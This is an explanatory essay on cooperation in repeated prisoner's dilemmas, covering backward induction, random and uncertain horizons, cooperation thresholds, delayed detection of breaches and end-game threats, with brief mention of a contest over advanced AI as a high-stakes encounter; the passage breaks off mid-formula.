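# Cooperation When Nobody Knows Which Round Is the Last: Uncertain Horizons, Random Endings and a Decisive Encounter over Advanced AI

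## Why does a known last round destroy cooperation?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its oldest subjects is the repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice round after round and remember what happened before. Repetition gives selfish players a reason to treat each other well, because whoever cheats today can expect worse treatment tomorrow. Game theorists call this effect the shadow of the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of a customer who tips better in a local restaurant than in a distant one. In the last round, players have no later treatment to worry about, so this reason to cooperate disappears. If everybody knows in advance which round is the last, cooperation also breaks down in the earlier rounds, from the end of the game back to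 the start.

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. In the abstract version, staying silent is called "cooperating", confessing is called "defecting", and the players score points. A lone defector gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and a lone cooperator gets the "sucker's payoff", S = 0. Two cooperators get R = 3 each, and two defectors get P = 1 each. The table lists the row player's points first.

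| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores 5 points by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, it scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, and a player can see this from its own payoffs alone. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its move alone. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

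In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in succession. The colleagues did not defect in every round, which seemed to count against John Nash's equilibrium concept. Nash replied in written comments that a hundred linked rounds do not test what people should do in a single round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the same comments he distinguished games of fixed length from games that may end after any round, and pointed out that cooperation can be an equilibrium in games with no fixed end.

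### Four rounds, solved from the end

Nash's comments contained a strategy now called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Suppose two players use it in a game of exactly four rounds. Each gets 3 points a round, or 12 in all. A player who instead defects in round one gets 5 and then 1, 1 and 1, or 8 in all, so the threat of retaliation works. Defecting first in round two yields 10, which is still less than 12. Waiting until round three yields 12, so the player is indifferent. Waiting until round four yields 14, because the partner has no later round in which to retaliate.

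So each player plans to cooperate for three rounds and defect in the fourth, which would leave both with 10. But a player who expects this of its partner can get 12 by defecting in round three instead (3, 3, 5 and 1). If both do this, each ends up with 8. A player who expects that can get 10 by defecting from round two (3, 5, 1 and 1), and if both do so, they get 6 each. The same reasoning then leads both to defect from the start, where each gets 4 and there is no earlier round to move to. At each step, a player expects to gain 2 points by defecting a round earlier than its partner, but both lose 2 when the partner does the same.

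This story supposes that the players begin with grim trigger, but backward induction, which solves a game from its last round back to its first, gives the same result for any strategies. In round four, whatever has happened before, the players face a single prisoner's dilemma with nothing after it, so both defect. In round three, both players know that they will defect in round four regardless of what they do now, so round four is worth a fixed 1 point to each of them. Adding that point to every cell of the table leaves defection exactly as attractive as before, so they defect in round three too. Rounds three and four are then worth a fixed 2 points when the players consider round two, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in rounds two and one.

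| Round | Fixed value of later rounds | Defect or cooperate against a cooperator | Defect or cooperate against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 or 3 | 1 or 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 or 4 | 2 or 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 or 5 | 3 or 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 or 6 | 4 or 3 |

The same reasoning applies to any known number of rounds, not just four. With a thousand rounds, each player would forgo 2,000 points. Both players always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach.

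### What the argument depends on

For cooperation to collapse from the first round, the players need common knowledge of which round is last, not just individual knowledge of it. To defect in round four of a four-round game, a player has to know that the game ends there. To defect in round three, it also has to know that its partner knows this, since otherwise the partner might still reward good behaviour in round four. To defect in round two, it has to know that the partner knows that it knows. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so a hundred-round game needs about a hundred layers.

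Rationality has to be common knowledge too, which means that each player is rational, knows the other is rational, knows the other knows this, and so on. "Rational" here means only that a player picks the move with the highest expected payoff for itself. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that if players have common knowledge of rationality in a game of perfect information, they reach the backward-induction outcome. Perfect information means that the players move in turn and see every earlier move, so the theorem covers close relatives of the prisoner's dilemma but not the version with simultaneous moves.

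One related game starts with five one-dollar bills on a table. Two players take turns picking up one or two bills, and the game ends when somebody takes two or the bills run out. If both always took one, the first player would finish with three dollars and the second with two. But a first player who reasons backwards from the last bill takes two immediately, which ends the game with three dollars still on the table.

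Ken Binmore had questioned this kind of reasoning in 1987. Suppose the first player takes a single bill. According to the theory, a rational player never does this, so the second player now has evidence that the first is not rational in the required sense or does not think as the theory supposes. The second player may then have no reason to keep using the theory to predict the first player's moves, so the first might do well to take one bill on purpose. Binmore holds that rational players would not necessarily return to their backward-induction strategies after such a deviation. The objection doesn't refute Aumann's theorem, which assumes common knowledge of rationality, but it does make that assumption look fragile, because a single move can undermine it. Even a slight doubt about the other player's rationality can make cooperation worth trying, and people in experiments do cooperate for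 much of a long game whose end they know.

The remaining assumption is that the single round, which game theorists call the stage game, has only one equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves the players no choice about how to behave in the last round, so they cannot use it as a reward or a threat. A stage game with more than one equilibrium gives them that choice. For example, the table above could include a third move, "sever relations", with each player losing 2 points if both sever and 3 if only one does. A player whose partner severs would then do better by severing too, so mutual severing would be a second equilibrium, with a bad outcome for both.

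Now the players can agree to cooperate for three rounds and defect in the fourth, and to sever relations in round four if either defects earlier. Keeping the agreement gives each player 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 10. Cheating in round three gives the cheater 3 + 3 + 5 − 2 = 9, and cheating earlier gives less, because the partner then defects in each round between the cheating and round four. Cooperation therefore lasts through the next-to-last round, even though everyone knows when the game will end.

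Benoit and Krishna proved a general result of this kind in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985). Under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The condition that matters here is that each player has two stage-game equilibria that pay it different amounts, as in the example (1 or −2). *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), by the same economists, proposed treating every repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an "end-game", and asking whether the players can threaten one another severely enough in the end-game. If they can, this prevents the unravelling, and threats within the main game sustain cooperation in the earlier rounds. The usual lesson therefore needs substantial qualification. A known end destroys cooperation when the players have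 no effective threats left to make at the end, and the prisoner's dilemma is the clearest case.

### Punishment without a known last round

Without a known last round, grim trigger can deter defection again. A player who defects against it gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on how likely later rounds are and how much the player cares about them. The threat is also credible, because once one player is going to defect forever, the other can do no better than to defect too. Neither player has to act against its own interest to carry out the punishment.

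Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, turned this observation into a theorem about infinitely repeated games, or "supergames". If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the stage game. They do this by agreeing that after any deviation they will all switch to that equilibrium for good. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the grim trigger strategy.

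Friedman's theorem is one of the folk theorems, so called because the basic idea circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. Patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could still get if all the others did their worst to it. This may be less than the player gets in a stage-game equilibrium. Harsher punishments therefore support more outcomes than Friedman's do, but they may also hurt the punishers.

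Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, dealt with that difficulty for players who care somewhat less about the future than about the present. In their two-player construction, both players punish for a limited number of rounds, and a player who fails to punish is punished in turn. With more players, they needed a further technical condition so that the group could reward those who had punished.

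In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting, the same as under mutual defection, so the extra severity adds little. The folk theorem shows that repetition permits many equilibria, including steady cooperation, permanent mutual defection, and an arrangement in which one player defects every fourth round and the other tolerates it, for averages of 3.5 and 2.25 points. An open-ended future therefore makes cooperation possible among selfish players, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it over the alternatives. Nearly any outcome is possible in an endless game, whereas defection is the only equilibrium outcome when the end is known, even after a million rounds. This contrast is called the "finite horizon paradox."

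In the cases so far, only the cheated partner punishes a defector. Many real players have several partners, one after another or all at once. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory to communities whose members keep changing partners, where a defection against one member brings sanctions from others. A player's reputation, meaning what others expect of it given what they know of its past conduct, then matters. The paper also gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation although each member knows only its own experience. Cheated members stop cooperating with the people they meet next, those people do the same, and the breakdown spreads until it reaches the original cheat.

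Reputation can give a player a reason to cooperate even in its last round with a partner. Suppose the player could gain 2 points by defecting in that round, but two later partners would hear of it and each defect for two rounds in response. The player would then lose 8 points. Holding back for this reason is reputational restraint. It fails when the player has no later dealings with anyone, or when the stakes of the last round far exceed what other partners could withhold. The player then has the same incentive to defect as in round four.

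### Decisive encounters

A decisive encounter is either the last one or one whose stakes exceed the value of all later encounters combined. Either way, the threat of later punishment cannot outweigh what a player would gain by defecting.

If one round in a long series is worth a hundred times the usual points, defecting against a cooperator in that round gains 200 points. A partner who retaliates takes back 2 points in each ordinary round, so it would take a hundred more rounds to cancel the gain. A war that leaves the loser unable to retaliate would be decisive in this sense. So would a contest over advanced AI, if it gave the winner a lasting advantage over everyone else.

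Players may be uncertain about such an encounter in three ways that are easy to confuse. They may be sure that it will come but not know when, like players told that the game will end after a randomly chosen round. They may not know whether it will come at all. They may also fail to recognise it when it comes, and this is independent of the other two. Someone who could never have predicted the date may still recognise when it arrives that nothing can be held against them after this round, and the reasoning for round four then applies in full. Someone who doesn't recognise it will behave as in any other round.

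## How does a random end bring cooperation back?

Suppose the players of the four-round game roll a four-sided die after every round and stop when it shows a one. The game still lasts four rounds on average, but nobody knows which round will be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. Whether the players can now cooperate depends on how likely another round is.

An indefinite game has a known probability of ending after each round. This probability is the hazard, h, here 0.25. The continuation probability, δ = 1 − h, is the chance that another round follows, here 0.75. Both are constant in this section, although a real hazard may rise or fall over time.

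### The cooperation threshold

Let both players use grim trigger, and let W stand for the total that a player expects from cooperating. The player gets R now and, with probability δ, reaches another round in which its prospects are exactly what they were before. So W = R + δW, which gives

W = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T now. If the game continues, both players defect from then on and get P a round, so defecting is worth

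T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the cooperation threshold, δ*, the lowest continuation probability at which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Continuation probability (δ) | Expected further rounds | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting now |
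|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 30 | 14 |

In the die game, cooperation is worth 12 points, the same as four rounds of cooperation in the fixed game. But in the fixed game, a player could wait until round four to defect and escape punishment. Waiting does not help in the die game, because a player in any round still expects three more, so defection is as unattractive later as it was in round one.

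Grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so no other strategy can support steady mutual cooperation below δ*, as Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Milder punishments need a higher δ. If the players defect for two rounds after a breach and then return to cooperation, the cheater gains 2 points and loses 2δ + 2δ² on average, so δ has to be at least about 0.62. A single round of punishment is never quite enough with these payoffs, since the cheater gains 2 points for certain and loses 2 only if another round follows.

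Modest changes in the payoffs can move the threshold δ* from one side of the actual continuation probability to the other. Dal Bó designed two games to test this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. Both have a temptation payoff of 100 and a sucker's payoff of 10. In the first, mutual cooperation pays 65 and mutual defection 35, so δ* is about 0.54. In the second, they pay 75 and 45, so δ* is about 0.45. When the continuation probability is 0.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second game.

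Some cooperative arrangements can work even when δ is below δ*. With the running payoffs, the players could take turns exploiting each other, with permanent defection as the penalty for refusing a turn. The player being exploited gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, instead of 1 in each, which is worth accepting once δ reaches 0.25. *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) uses a game with a much wider gap between the two thresholds, where mutual cooperation needs a δ above 0.86 and taking turns needs only 0.28. With the running payoffs, though, turn-taking yields less than steady cooperation, and the player who goes second has to trust the first to honour the arrangement.

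### How many further rounds the players must expect

The same condition takes a more intuitive form if the one-off gain from defecting stands on one side and the later losses on the other:

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further rounds, and 1/(1 − δ) is the expected total including the present round. Dividing by R − P shows that the players must expect at least (T − R)/(R − P) further rounds. With the running payoffs, the minimum is one further round, because the one-off gain equals the loss in each later round.

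Two players can sustain cooperation if they expect to meet just once more, on average, but not if they know they will meet exactly a thousand more times. That expectation must hold in every round, however long they have cooperated, because players can punish a defection only in later rounds. If the hazard rises to 0.6 after fifty years of cooperation, the players expect only two-thirds of a further round, and grim trigger stops working.

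### Why a chance of ending acts like impatience

So far the players have cared as much about a point in a later round as about a point now. Suppose instead that they discount a point for each round they have to wait, so that a point in the next round, if that round happens, is worth only β of a point today. Since the next round happens with probability 1 − h, the present value of a point in it is β(1 − h), and a point in the round after that is worth [β(1 − h)]². The derivation still holds with β(1 − h) in place of δ.

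The effects of the hazard and the players' impatience therefore multiply. With a hazard of 0.4 and β = 0.9, the effective discount factor is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, just enough for cooperation. With the same hazard and β = 0.8, it is 0.48 and cooperation fails, although it would have survived either the hazard or the impatience alone.

A patient player in a game that may end soon is thus in the same strategic position as an impatient player in a game that never ends. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states that any pair of strategies yields the same expected payoffs in both games, once the payoffs are on the same scale, but not the same spread of results. Steady cooperation in an endless game with β = 0.75 is worth exactly 12 points. In the die game it yields 3 points a quarter of the time and 30 or more about 7.5% of the time, and the average is 12.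 Players who dislike risk may care about this difference, and Fréchette and Yuksel found that people respond slightly differently to the two situations.

Kovarik and colleagues also use the equivalence in a setting without repetition. Two AI agents face a single prisoner's dilemma, but first a device shows them a simulation of their encounter. The simulated agents have watched a further simulation before acting, and so on. At each level there is a fixed chance that the device runs no further simulation, so the nesting eventually stops. The agents cannot tell whether they are real or simulated, and they care only about the points the real pair will earn.

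Suppose the agents use grim trigger and have seen only cooperation so far, and the device runs each further simulation with probability p. An agent about to defect is real with probability 1 − p, and then it gains 2 points by defecting. With probability p it is simulated, and its real counterpart will see the defection and end up with 1 point instead of 3. Cooperation is worthwhile if p is at least 0.5, the same threshold as before. This result holds only if the agents cannot tell whether their encounter is the real one. If the device shows only one simulation, with no others inside it, agents who have watched it know they are real, and both defect.

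### What if a breach takes time to discover?

In the derivation above, the partner sees a breach at once and answers it in the next round. Real partners may take much longer. Suppose that the answer comes only after k rounds, and that until then the cheater keeps defecting while the partner, unaware, keeps cooperating. The cheater collects T for k rounds instead of one, and the condition for cooperation becomes

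δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left-hand side is the chance that the game is still going when the partner responds to a breach. With the running payoffs, this chance must be at least one half for cooperation to hold. So the chance that the game ends in any single round matters less than the chance that it ends before the partner detects the breach and responds.

For example, two parties to an agreement might count their payoffs every month, with a 5% chance each month that their dealings end for good. Keeping the agreement is worth 60 points to each. If inspectors find a breach and the injured party responds within three months, there is an 86% chance that the two are still dealing with each other by then. Cheating is then worth only about 31 points, so cooperation holds easily.

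If discovery and response take eighteen months instead, and nothing else changes, the chance of still being in the game falls to 40%, cheating is worth about 68 points, and the agreement fails. The agreement holds only if the delay is thirteen months or less.

Quick detection can also make up for a high hazard. If responding to a breach took three months, the parties could sustain cooperation even at a monthly hazard of 20%, since the chance of surviving three such months is 51%. An estimate of when the end might come is therefore little use for predicting restraint without an estimate of how long a breach could stay hidden.

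Slow detection does most of its damage by letting a party cheat repeatedly. A party that cheated only in the first month would gain 2 points and expect to lose about 16, even with the eighteen-month delay. Cheating once would be worthwhile only if the breach were valuable enough to outweigh the expected loss.

### Why the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain

A player who meets grim trigger should cooperate once δ reaches δ*. But the best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every continuation probability, even 0.99. Economists have often assumed that players who can cooperate in equilibrium will do so. Dal Bó and Fréchette criticise this assumption because many laboratory subjects keep defecting when δ is above δ*.

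At δ*, a player that is certain its partner will cooperate is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the slightest doubt makes defection the better choice. A more demanding threshold is the level δ must reach before a player should cooperate with no idea what its partner will do. The next table gives the expected totals at δ = 0.6 when each player either uses grim trigger or always defects.

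| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 6.5 | 2.5 |

When the chance of another round is 0.6, grim trigger earns 1 point more than always defecting against a partner who uses grim trigger, and 1 point less against a partner who always defects. A player who thinks the two partners equally likely is therefore indifferent between the strategies. That player should choose grim trigger if the chance is higher than 0.6 and always defect if it is lower. The general formula for this threshold is (T + P − S − R)/(T − S).

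John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the underlying idea, risk dominance, in 1988. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) applied this idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and argued that many cooperative equilibria, including some cases of collusion between two firms, are implausible because defection risk-dominates them. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a threshold stricter than δ* from axioms about how players choose between equilibria. In *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (2015), Blonski and Spagnolo reached the same threshold by comparing the riskiness of cooperation with the safety of permanent defection.

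The threshold can also be read as one point on a scale of how confident a player must be that its partner will cooperate. With the running payoffs, the player must be certain at δ = 0.5, 50% confident at 0.6, 20% confident at 0.75 and only about 6% confident at 0.9. A longer expected future helps because a player who defects loses more, and because the loss from misplaced trust is smaller relative to the possible gain from trusting.

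The stricter risk-dominance threshold, unlike δ*, depends on the sucker's payoff, S. If S fell from 0 to −5, the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.8, but δ* would remain 0.5 because a player who is sure its partner will cooperate never expects to receive S. Two relationships with the same temptation to cheat and the same punishment for cheating can therefore differ greatly in how readily cooperation starts if betrayal does far more harm in one than in the other.

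The choice of 50% is a convention, and real players have more than two strategies to consider, but the threshold has some independent support. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, showed that above the threshold there is an equilibrium that persists despite small disturbances to the payoffs and imperfect observation of the other player's moves. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise after any other outcome.

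Other circumstances may call for a different figure. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) proposes a separate threshold for players who can talk before they choose their strategies. Martinez-Martinez and Normann extend the measure to larger groups, where they expect the number of players to matter even if δ* stays the same. For example, if one defector is enough to end cooperation, a player who thinks each partner has an even chance of cooperating would expect a 50% chance of success with one partner but only 12.5% with three.

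### When the present round is unusually valuable

All the thresholds so far assume that every round is worth the same. If today's payoffs are instead m times the usual ones and all later rounds are ordinary, cooperation requires at least m expected further rounds, because the gain from defecting grows m-fold while the punishment stays the same. At δ = 0.9, players can sustain cooperation in a round worth up to nine times the usual. A round worth a hundred times the usual requires a δ above 0.99, and no δ can sustain cooperation in a huge round that the players know is the last.

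Large rounds may also recur, in which case expectations about them affect cooperation in ordinary rounds. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied this problem among firms that keep prices high by tacit agreement. In each period, all the firms observe demand and then set prices simultaneously, and the cheapest firm can take the whole market. If any firm undercuts the agreed price, they all compete their profits away from then on. The gain from undercutting grows with current demand, but the punishment depends on average future demand, so collusion is hardest to sustain during a boom.

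The firms can adapt by giving up some of the profit from cooperation in booms, so that the threat of punishment still deters undercutting. For example, two firms face slumps and booms with equal probability, and δ is 0.6, so they expect 1.5 further periods. At the monopoly price, each earns 1 in a slump and 5 in a boom, or 3 on average. A firm that slightly undercuts the other in a boom gains the other's 5 but loses 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 in expected future profit, so the monopoly price cannot last. If the firms lower their boom price until each earns only 3, undercutting gains 3 and costs 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the agreement just holds.

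This solution requires an intermediate price. If the firms could choose only between the monopoly price and full competition, they would compete in every boom and earn nothing in them. The average future profit would fall to 0.5, so undercutting in a slump would gain 1 and cost only 0.75, and collusion would fail in slumps too. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that, in general, an all-or-nothing choice weakens the punishment and leaves fewer situations in which firms can collude. The example is an extreme case, because the expectation of failure at high stakes also ends cooperation at low stakes.

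As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner point to American railways in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and cement prices, which all seemed to show fiercer competition when demand was high. The common view was that price wars happen in recessions. They assume, however, that demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next. If booms tend to last, the temptation to cheat is weaker than in their model, because a firm that cheats at the start of a boom also loses its share of several good periods. The temptation is stronger if a slump usually follows, because the firm then has less to lose.

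## What if the end has a latest date, or may never come?

The die game has no latest possible round. Suppose the players keep the die but also agree to stop after round 100 if it has not shown a one by then. This rule will almost certainly make no difference to when the game ends, because the chance of reaching round 100 is about one in two trillion. A player in round one still expects almost exactly three further rounds, three times the minimum needed for cooperation when the chance of ending is the same in every round. In theory, though, the rule prevents cooperation from the first round.

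Players who reach round 100 know that it is the last, so both defect, and by backward induction they also defect in every earlier round, as in the four-round game. The die does not change this because the players cannot affect it. Each player then expects 4 points instead of 12 because of a round they would almost never have played. The argument does not depend on the probability of reaching the last round, so a limit of a million rounds would have the same effect, provided it is common knowledge.

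Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, modelled games that are certain to be finite but whose length is uncertain, and found no cooperative equilibria. Carroll therefore questioned how much the cooperative equilibria of infinitely repeated games matter. But the backward-induction argument needs a latest possible end date, and a game can be certain to end without having one. The original die game, for example, ends with probability one but could always last another round.

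Most human relationships seem to have a latest date, since no two people alive today will still be dealing with each other in 150 years. But if two people meet monthly, backward induction from that date requires about 1,800 layers of knowledge about each other's knowledge. The gain that starts the unravelling can also be tiny. In the capped die game, planning in round one to defect in round 100 adds less than a trillionth of a point to a player's expected total.

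Some game theorists therefore accept approximate equilibria, in which no player could raise its total by more than a small amount. This approach has a weakness, Benoît and Krishna note, because a loss that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with what is left of it. A player who reached round 100 would gain 2 full points by defecting. Cooperation can also survive if the players do not share the same information about the end. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) shows this for players who each privately know a different latest date, and *Time Flies* (Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris) argues it for players who are unsure which round they are in.

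### A hazard that rises or falls

Cooperation can unravel even when the game has no latest possible round. Suppose the continuation probability δ is 0.9 after each of the first ten rounds and 0.2 after every later one. With the running payoffs, players cannot sustain even taking turns to exploit each other when δ stays below 0.25, so both defect from round 11 onwards. In round 10, they know that the rest of the game, if it takes place, will be worth 1.25 points to each of them whatever they do now. They therefore defect in round 10 as they would in a last round, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round.

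A player in round one of this game expects almost six further rounds. But the earlier condition requires at least one expected further round in which the players would still be cooperating, and this game has none.

If δ falls to 0.4 instead of 0.2, it is still below the cooperation threshold of 0.5, so steady cooperation is impossible from round 11. But the players can take turns exploiting each other, and they can use this arrangement as a reward for earlier cooperation. They might agree to toss a coin at the start of round 11 to decide who exploits the other first. Before the toss, each expects about 4.2 points from round 11 onwards, compared with 1.7 if both always defect. A player who cheats in round 10 would gain 2 points immediately but lose 2.25 later, on average, so cooperation can hold through round 10.

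In other prisoner's dilemmas, taking turns cannot preserve cooperation in this way, and a fall below δ* is enough to prevent any cooperation. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which δ declines towards 0.5 without ever reaching it. Mutual cooperation pays 2 points, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone cooperator loses 3. If a lone defector gets 4, δ* is 0.5, so δ always stays above it, and the players can sustain cooperation if the decline is slow enough. If a lone defector gets 5, δ* is 0.6, and permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome however slow the decline. Even if δ started at 0.995 and took 160 rounds to fall below 0.6, the players would defect from round one, although the chance of playing that long would be less than one in a billion billion.

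Benoît and Krishna conclude that the distinction between finite and infinite games is of limited use, since the two versions of their example have the same endless horizon and the same declining δ and differ only in their payoffs.

A high hazard undermines cooperation less if it is temporary. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a crisis ends the players' dealings after the present round, but the hazard drops to 10% if they get through it. They have a 30% chance of reaching a future that would last ten rounds on average, so the expected number of further rounds is three. A player who cheats during the crisis gains 2 points now but loses an average of 6 later, so cooperation can hold even though the relationship will probably end after the present round.

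*Reciprocal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated with random horizon* (Manuel and Tejada, 1995) derives conditions for cooperation when the hazard changes over time, including when it steadily rises or falls. It assumes that both players use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If players use grim trigger instead, a steadily falling hazard makes cooperation hardest to sustain in round one, so cooperation that is worthwhile then remains worthwhile throughout. If the hazard steadily rises, cooperation must still be worthwhile at the level the hazard eventually reaches.

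That makes beliefs about very distant rounds important. In *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, Arribas and Urbano (2000) considered players who agree on the probability that the game will end in each round. When the players have a finite number of moves to choose from, cooperation depends on the ratio between the ending probabilities of successive rounds far in the future. If the ratio settles at 0.75, as in the die game, δ settles at 0.75 too. If the ratio tends to zero, the game becomes almost certain to end in whatever round the players have reached, and cooperation is impossible.

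Some ordinary-looking beliefs have this property. Suppose the number of rounds follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, a bell-shaped curve with most of its weight between 80 and 120. The ratio then tends to zero, and δ falls below 0.25 for good at about round 400. The chance of the game lasting that long is about one in 10¹¹², yet in theory cooperation in round one depends on it. Nobody could know such a probability accurately or be sure that a rival had the same figure in mind, so the result is a weak prediction about real players. But it shows that knowing the average length and a margin of error is not enough to determine whether cooperation can be an equilibrium.

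### Cooperation in ever smaller amounts

In all these games, players can only cooperate or defect, so the smallest temptation to defect is a fixed amount (1 point with the running payoffs, from defecting against a defector). Once further play is too unlikely for its gains to outweigh even that amount, cooperation ends and the unravelling begins. Players who can adjust how much they cooperate in small steps can reduce the temptation.

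Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which δ falls towards zero but never reaches it. For an important class of these games, they found a necessary and sufficient condition on how δ declines for there to be equilibria other than repeating the single-round equilibrium forever. Benoît and Krishna explain that games in this class have a continuous range of actions, payoffs that change smoothly with those actions, and an outcome that is better for every player than the single-round equilibrium.

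A made-up example shows why fine adjustment helps. In each round, two partners choose how much to contribute to a common project. A contribution of x raises the other partner's payoff by x and lowers the contributor's own payoff by x². If there is only one round, neither contributes anything, although both would do best if each gave ½. If both contribute a small amount x, each gains almost x, while a partner who cheats by contributing nothing saves only x². Halving the contributions roughly halves the gains from cooperation but cuts the gain from cheating to a quarter. However unlikely the next round is, some contribution is small enough that the fear of losing future cooperation deters cheating.

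Let xₜ be the contribution in round t and δₜ the chance that another round follows. Counting only the next round and ignoring its small cost, cheating does not pay if

xₜ² ≤ δₜ xₜ₊₁.

Taking logarithms gives

ln xₜ ≤ ½ ln δₜ + ½ ln xₜ₊₁.

The same inequality holds for xₜ₊₁. Substituting it repeatedly gives

ln x₁ ≤ ½ ln δ₁ + ¼ ln δ₂ + ⅛ ln δ₃ + …

Each δ has half the weight of the one before it. If the sum on the right falls without limit, x₁ must be zero and no cooperation is possible. If the sum stays finite, the partners can contribute something. This is Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition:

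Σ 2⁻ᵗ ln δₜ > −∞.

The chance of another round can fall tenfold each time, from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 and so on, and still meet the condition. Benoît and Krishna say that a sequence meeting the condition "declines slowly", though a tenfold fall each round is very fast by ordinary standards. The condition fails if the chance is squared each time, going from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸.

The contributions may be tiny compared with the ideal of ½. With the tenfold decline, the partners could contribute 0.005 in the first round, 0.0005 in the second and 0.00005 in the third. A partner who cheated in the first round would save 0.000025 and lose about twice that in expected future gains. These small contributions can support much more cooperation in earlier rounds.

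Suppose the game starts with ten rounds in which δ is 0.9, so the tenfold decline begins after round 11. The partners contribute 0.005 in round 11, and the threat of losing this and the smaller contributions that follow supports a contribution of 0.07 in round 10. Adding the threat of losing that contribution supports 0.25 in round 9, and the same reasoning gives 0.47 in round 8 and the full ½ in every earlier round. Backward induction therefore supports cooperation here, although it usually leads to defection from the first round.

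### What the players can still lose at the end

Benoît and Krishna's synthesis turns this into a general method. For any end-game that follows the finite stretch of play, they look for a good and a bad equilibrium for each player. The threat against a player is the difference between its payoffs in the two. In games with finely adjustable actions and an inefficient single-round equilibrium, any threat above zero is enough to support nearly the full range of outcomes if the players are patient and the finite stretch is long. In the prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs, a threat slightly above 2 points is enough because it outweighs the gain from cheating in the last ordinary round.

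The threat can also come from a different game played after the last round. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, cheating in the last round gains a player 3 points. Before the game, both players pay a small sum into a joint account, which earns interest and holds 8 points by the end. Each then announces a division of the money, and they receive it only if their announcements match. Splitting the money equally and giving it all to one player are both equilibria. A player who cheats in the last round can therefore lose their equal share of 4 points, which outweighs the 3 points gained by cheating.

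They suggest that the gold watch traditionally given to retiring employees may serve a similar purpose. It is worth little compared with a lifetime's wages, but it only has to outweigh what the employee could gain by misbehaving near the end. A latest date therefore does much less damage to cooperation when the players have left something valuable to settle after it.

### When the end may never come

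The players may also agree that the end might never come. Let π be the probability that it doesn't, and let β again be the present value of a point in the next round if that round is certain to happen. An endless series of later rounds is worth β + β² + β³ + …, or β/(1 − β) present rounds. The possibility of an endless game therefore contributes

πβ/(1 − β)

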